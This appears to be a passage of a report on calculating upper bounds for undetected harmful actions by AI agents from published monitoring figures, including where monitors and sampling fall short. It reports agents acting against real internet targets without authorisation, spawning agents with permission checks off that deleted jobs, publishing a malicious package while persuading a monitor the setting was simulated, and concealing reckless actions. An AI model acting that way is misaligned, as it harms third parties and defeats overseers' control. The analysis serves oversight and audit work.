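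The upper bounds in this report don't depend on punishment, so they hold for an indifferent agent. The minimax rates' guarantee about undetected harm also still holds, but such an agent might do more harm in total. It has no reason to avoid tier A, where a harmful action does 100 units of damage and reviewers will probably find it afterwards, perhaps too late to repair the damage.

Stopping an agent does limit its later harm, whatever its goals. If reviewers read sampled actions immediately and the company stops every copy of the agent after the first finding, the agent takes 1/f harmful actions on average, including the one reviewers find. The table shows the resulting harm, in units.

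| Plan | Agent acts only in A | Only in B | Only in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 5,000 | 500 | 50 |
| Best for many acts | 225 | 175 | 170 |
| Best for one act, with a 0.3% floor | 111 | 222 | 333 |

These averages depend on quick review, because the agent can keep acting until reviewers reach its actions. Nobody yet knows how much current agents mind being stopped, so a company shouldn't lower its sampling rates on the assumption that the threat of punishment will deter some harmful actions.

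## What published monitoring figures can support

OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures on how they monitor the agents they use internally. To calculate an upper bound from these, an outsider needs to know how many items the log contains, how many of them reviewers drew at random, and how many of those were harmful. The figures below don't include all three for any one log, but they allow some rough calculations.

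### OpenAI's coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI said it monitored 99.9% of the traffic from its internal coding agents. Its monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads each full conversation, including the agent's reasoning and tool calls. IT Brief UK reports that the system covered tens of millions of trajectories in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, which OpenAI's safety and security teams reviewed. Many of these came from staff deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI keeps for rare and serious problems such as coherent scheming.

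If "tens of millions" of trajectories means between 10 and 100 million, the 1,000 that the teams reviewed make up between 0.001% and 0.01% of the total, the range that Pistillo and colleagues give. Alerts selected those 1,000, so reviewing them puts no upper bound on harm in the rest.

The lack of any highest-level alert is more informative, because the monitor read nearly everything. If it recognises a scheming trajectory with probability s, and its misses are independent, it misses all of D such trajectories with probability (1 − s)^D. At 95% confidence, the monitored traffic could then contain the following:

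| Monitor's sensitivity to scheming | Most scheming trajectories compatible with no alerts |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 1% | 298 |
| 0% | No limit |

These numbers are very low for tens of millions of trajectories, and even a mediocre monitor would be enough to support them. But independent misses are less plausible for scheming than for any other kind of harm, because a monitor that misses one scheming agent will probably miss other copies of the same agent.

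OpenAI's main evidence on sensitivity is that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of reports. Catching 20 out of 20 would rule out a sensitivity below 86%, while five out of five would rule out only one below 55%. Employees report what they happen to notice, so these cases are probably easier to catch than average.

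The unmonitored traffic matters more for a count bound. OpenAI put it at less than 0.1%, mostly from custom or local setups. In a log of 10 million trajectories, that could be up to 10,000. A cautious outsider would have to count all of them as harmful, as with the missing log entries discussed earlier.

OpenAI has since built a monitor that can pause an agent's session and alert the user. It tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which a model had previously misbehaved. OpenAI reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions and missed only low-severity ones. This is encouraging, but the test used only misbehaviour that somebody had already found.

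### Anthropic's sampling rates

In its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave separate rates for different kinds of internal traffic. It uses two kinds of monitor, and both cover most internal users. One reads only what the agent writes in a single exchange with the model. The other also reads the prompt, which usually contains earlier steps of the run. The last column below gives the largest number of harmful exchanges that would have more than a 5% chance of all going unread, if Anthropic draws exchanges at random.

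| Traffic | What the monitor reads | Share read | Harmful exchanges that could all go unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanges with written reasoning, from the most common agent software | Output | All | 0 |
| Other exchanges with written reasoning and signs of tool use | Output | 5% | 58 |
| Exchanges with actions, from the most common agent software | Prompt and output | 25% | 10 |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% | About 1,500 |
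| All traffic | Prompt and output | An extra 0.02% | About 15,000 |

The second kind of monitor also reads everything that the first kind flags.

A monitor that samples individual exchanges has several chances to read part of a long run. If a run has ten exchanges and each has a 25% chance of selection, the monitor reads at least one of them 94% of the time. With a 0.2% chance, that falls to 2%. However, the exchange it reads may come before the harmful action, so the monitor can read part of a run and still miss the harm.

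Anthropic published a fuller risk report in August. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), the rates had not changed, although the monitors that read prompts now used Claude Opus 4.8, a newer model. About half of the text from common agent software reached those monitors at some point. Anthropic described its 0.02% coverage of the remaining traffic as inconsistent, so an outsider can't treat it as a known sampling rate.

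All of these are rates at which AI models read the traffic. People read only about 50 trajectories a week, chosen from those the monitors flag.

### Fifty reviews among 50 to 100 million transcripts

Anthropic does not report how many transcripts its agents produce, but Pistillo and colleagues worked out an estimate from two figures that it does report. Its monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and they flag one or two in every thousand. The total is therefore

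100,000 / 0.002 = 50 million, or 100,000 / 0.001 = 100 million

transcripts a week. At that volume, people read between 0.00005% and 0.0001% of them. The estimate covers only Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

The estimate depends heavily on the flag rate. In April, Anthropic said its two monitors flagged 1% and 1.2% of monitored traffic. At those rates, 100,000 flags would imply only 8 to 10 million transcripts. The later rate is a better match for the later number of flags, but the difference between it and the April rates suggests that the monitors or the units had changed.

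It is also unclear what counts as one transcript. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August. If those agents produced all the transcripts, each would have started a new one every three to six minutes. Many transcripts must therefore cover short pieces of work, and one long task may produce hundreds of them.

Suppose that reviewers had chosen their 50 transcripts a week at random, recognised every harmful one, and found none. The upper bound at 95% confidence would be

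1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 5.8%

for one week. At 50 million transcripts, this allows 2.9 million harmful ones. After a year, the sample would have grown to 2,600 and the bound on the year's average would be 0.115%, or about 58,000 harmful transcripts a week at the lower volume and 115,000 at the higher one. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% would take almost 60 weeks. Ruling out one in a million would take about 1,150 years, and that rate would still allow 50 to 100 harmful transcripts every week.

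Even these weak bounds don't apply to the real reviews, because flags determined which 50 transcripts people read.

### What the monitors add

Monitors can support a much lower bound if the company knows their sensitivity. Suppose they catch a share s of harmful transcripts. Each one they catch is among the flags, so

harmful transcripts ≤ flags / s

With 100,000 flags a week and a sensitivity of 90%, there are at most about 111,000 harmful transcripts a week, or 0.11% to 0.22% of the total. This bound assumes that every flag is correct, so nobody has to read the flags to calculate it. It is close to the bound from a year of random reviews that found no harmful transcripts.

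Reading a random sample of the flags would lower the bound further. If reviewers drew 50 of the week's 100,000 flags at random and found them all harmless, at most 5.8% of the flags, or about 5,800, would be correct. Dividing by 90% gives at most about 6,500 harmful transcripts, or 0.006% to 0.013% of the total. Fifty reviews drawn from all the traffic gave a bound of 5.8% of all transcripts.

The improvement comes entirely from the assumed 90% detection rate, but the rates given earlier for Anthropic's monitors ranged from nearly 0% to 100%. The calculation also covers only monitored traffic. Reviewers at Anthropic currently look at the most worrying flags, which is a sensible way to find problems. Also reviewing a small random sample of the other flags would let them estimate how many real problems they miss there.

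Anthropic wrote in April that its automated pipeline found Mythos Preview being dishonest about its reckless actions, or trying to make them harder to notice, in less than 0.0002% of completions. This figure includes only the cases the pipeline detected. If it catches half of them, the true rate could be twice as high, and hidden misbehaviour is particularly easy to miss. Confirming the figure by random review would require checking about 1.5 million completions and finding no cases.

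Speed is another advantage of monitors. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, a person started reviewing it three minutes later, and the company stopped the run after another two and a half hours. Anthropic says its reviews almost always happen within a week. A surge of flags could lengthen these delays. If one incident produced 5,000 flags and reviewers still read 50 a week, reading them all would take almost two years, though reviewers would presumably work faster in an emergency.

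### The break-ins during cybersecurity tests

The incidents of 2026 test how well this monitoring works in practice. Besides the three break-ins described earlier, Anthropic found a fourth in August, which had happened during its cybersecurity tests in January. In its later assessment, Anthropic says the four incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

According to ai.rud.is, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all took place on traffic sampled at 0.2%. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's accounts. The April report said its offline monitoring did not cover most evaluations, and *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts after evaluations.

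If the 0.2% figure is right, monitoring was likely to miss all seven runs. If Anthropic sampled whole runs at that rate, the chance that a monitor would read any of the seven was 1.4%. If it sampled single exchanges and each run had 20 that were obviously harmful, the chance of reading at least one of those was about 24%.

A monitor that read every transcript could still have missed the most serious incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. When Anthropic ran the transcripts through its new offline monitors, they caught the other incidents but missed this one because they accepted the model's claim that its environment was simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

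In a letter, the office of US Representative Casar complains that nothing in Anthropic's response suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, also questions the company's confidence that it would notice if its models were seriously misbehaving.

Another case shows how much the rate of harm can vary between kinds of work. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with the usual safeguards removed and internet access deliberately allowed. ai.rud.is reports that in ten of those runs (8%), models acted against real targets on the internet without authorisation. A random sample of 50 of these runs would almost certainly include at least one of the ten. But if the 122 runs were mixed into a week's 50 million transcripts, 50 random reviews would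 have about a one in 100,000 chance of including any of them. A company's average rate can be low even when the rate in its riskiest work is very high, so the company should report that work as a separate tier.

### Agents that left no record

No sampling rate would have caught another incident in the August report because, according to ai.rud.is, an employee's AI use was not logged. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off. One of these deleted a large number of jobs, and people learned about the agents only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this without a record.

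The company has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the permission checks. The August report also said that offline monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters. To include this unmonitored work in a bound, Anthropic would need a count of it from another source, such as the servers that run the model.

A monitoring failure is easier to repair when the transcripts have been kept. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that disabled both the filters and the recording of their flags for outside contractors. The case concerned misuse by people, not harmful actions by agents. Anthropic still had the transcripts, so it could run another model over every message the contractors had sent. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and Anthropic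 found no evidence of concerning misuse in the 62 that did not come from authorised testing.

### Scanning 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's first search for break-ins missed the January incident because its list of about 141,000 transcripts was incomplete. The equivalent error in an election audit is an incomplete ballot manifest.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including those from many other evaluations and training runs. It first flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

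The company scanned every transcript in the set, so there is no sampling error. The remaining uncertainty is about the scan's sensitivity, and the four known incidents are only a small test of that. The scan found all four, which rules out a sensitivity below about 40% at 97.5% confidence. At 40% sensitivity, the scan would miss all of seven further incidents with probability 2.9%, and all of eight with probability 1.7%. Each of these two steps allows a 2.5% risk of error, so the result is compatible with up to seven further incidents at 95% confidence.

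That is a very low number for 481 million transcripts, but it holds only if the unknown incidents are as easy to find as the known ones. The scan's designers already knew what the four known incidents looked like, and all four came from tests by the same outside partner. The first stage would have excluded any incident that left no sign of internet access in the transcript. The scan also gives no upper bound on other kinds of harm, such as deleted jobs or disabled tests.

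### Wider monitoring since August

On August 31, Anthropic announced that it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its most advanced agents. It had also built a classifier that detects escape attempts and unexpected internet access in test environments. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic deployed a similar classifier in higher-risk training environments and was working on controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

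Blocking is an improvement for irreversible actions. But "most" is too imprecise for an outsider to calculate a bound. If the monitors missed 1% of 50 million weekly transcripts, 500,000 would go unread each week. OpenAI's November account has the same problem because, as Pistillo and colleagues note, it describes monitoring in "most" deployment settings.

### What a company would have to publish

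The table compares what an outsider needs with the closest figures from each company.

| What an outsider needs | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The number of items, checked against a count from outside the log | Tens of millions of trajectories in five months | 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, as estimated by Pistillo and colleagues |
| A limit on the number of items missing from the log or the review | Less than 0.1% of coding traffic unmonitored | "Most" other internal agent use now monitored |
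| The size of a random sample for final review, and the number found harmful | About 1,000 reviewed, selected by alerts | About 50 a week reviewed, selected from flags |
| The share of seeded harmful examples that the whole review catches | All cases reported by employees flagged by the monitor | 4 of 5 planted transcripts passed on by the second stage |

The company should also publish its criteria for classifying an action as harmful, the unit it counts, and the dates when it changed models or monitors. If it samples tiers at different rates, it should give the figures for each tier.

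A useful disclosure could be very short. Suppose a company reported that its log for June contained 60 million transcripts, that a separate gateway had counted 60.03 million, and that reviewers had read 3,000 random transcripts and found none harmful. Suppose they had also caught 96 of 100 seeds. At 97.5% confidence, their sensitivity was at least 90%, so an outsider could calculate

3.69 / (3,000 × 0.90) = 0.137%

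for the logged transcripts, or about 82,000 harmful ones. Adding the 30,000 missing transcripts gives an upper bound of about 112,000, or 0.19% of the total. The company would have to read about 14 times as many transcripts as Anthropic's staff do now. It wouldn't have to reveal what any of them contained.

The outsider would still have to trust the company's numbers. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want government assessors or other independent reviewers to check what companies report. They warn that in the most extensive independent assessment of an AI company so far, the company redacted most of the decisive evidence. They also propose confidential reports to a regulator, which might make companies more willing to share such evidence.

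### What the law requires

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents (*New York RAISE Act*, from the news site The Paypers, November 2026). Incident reports can describe only detected harm. Illinois's SB 315 also requires annual independent audits from 2028 (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, from the law firm Morrison Foerster, July 2026). Neither summary mentions a duty to report the number of agent actions, the size of a random sample or the results of seeded tests, though an auditor in Illinois might ask for them.

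Pistillo and colleagues conclude that existing and proposed rules largely do not require specific information about how much work and review companies hand over to AI agents. They suggest that companies report the miss rate described earlier and the time from an agent's action until somebody has dealt with the problem. The miss rate would provide the sensitivity, which today's figures lack. Regulators would also have to ask for the total number of actions and the results of a random sample to get an upper bound on the rate of harmful actions.
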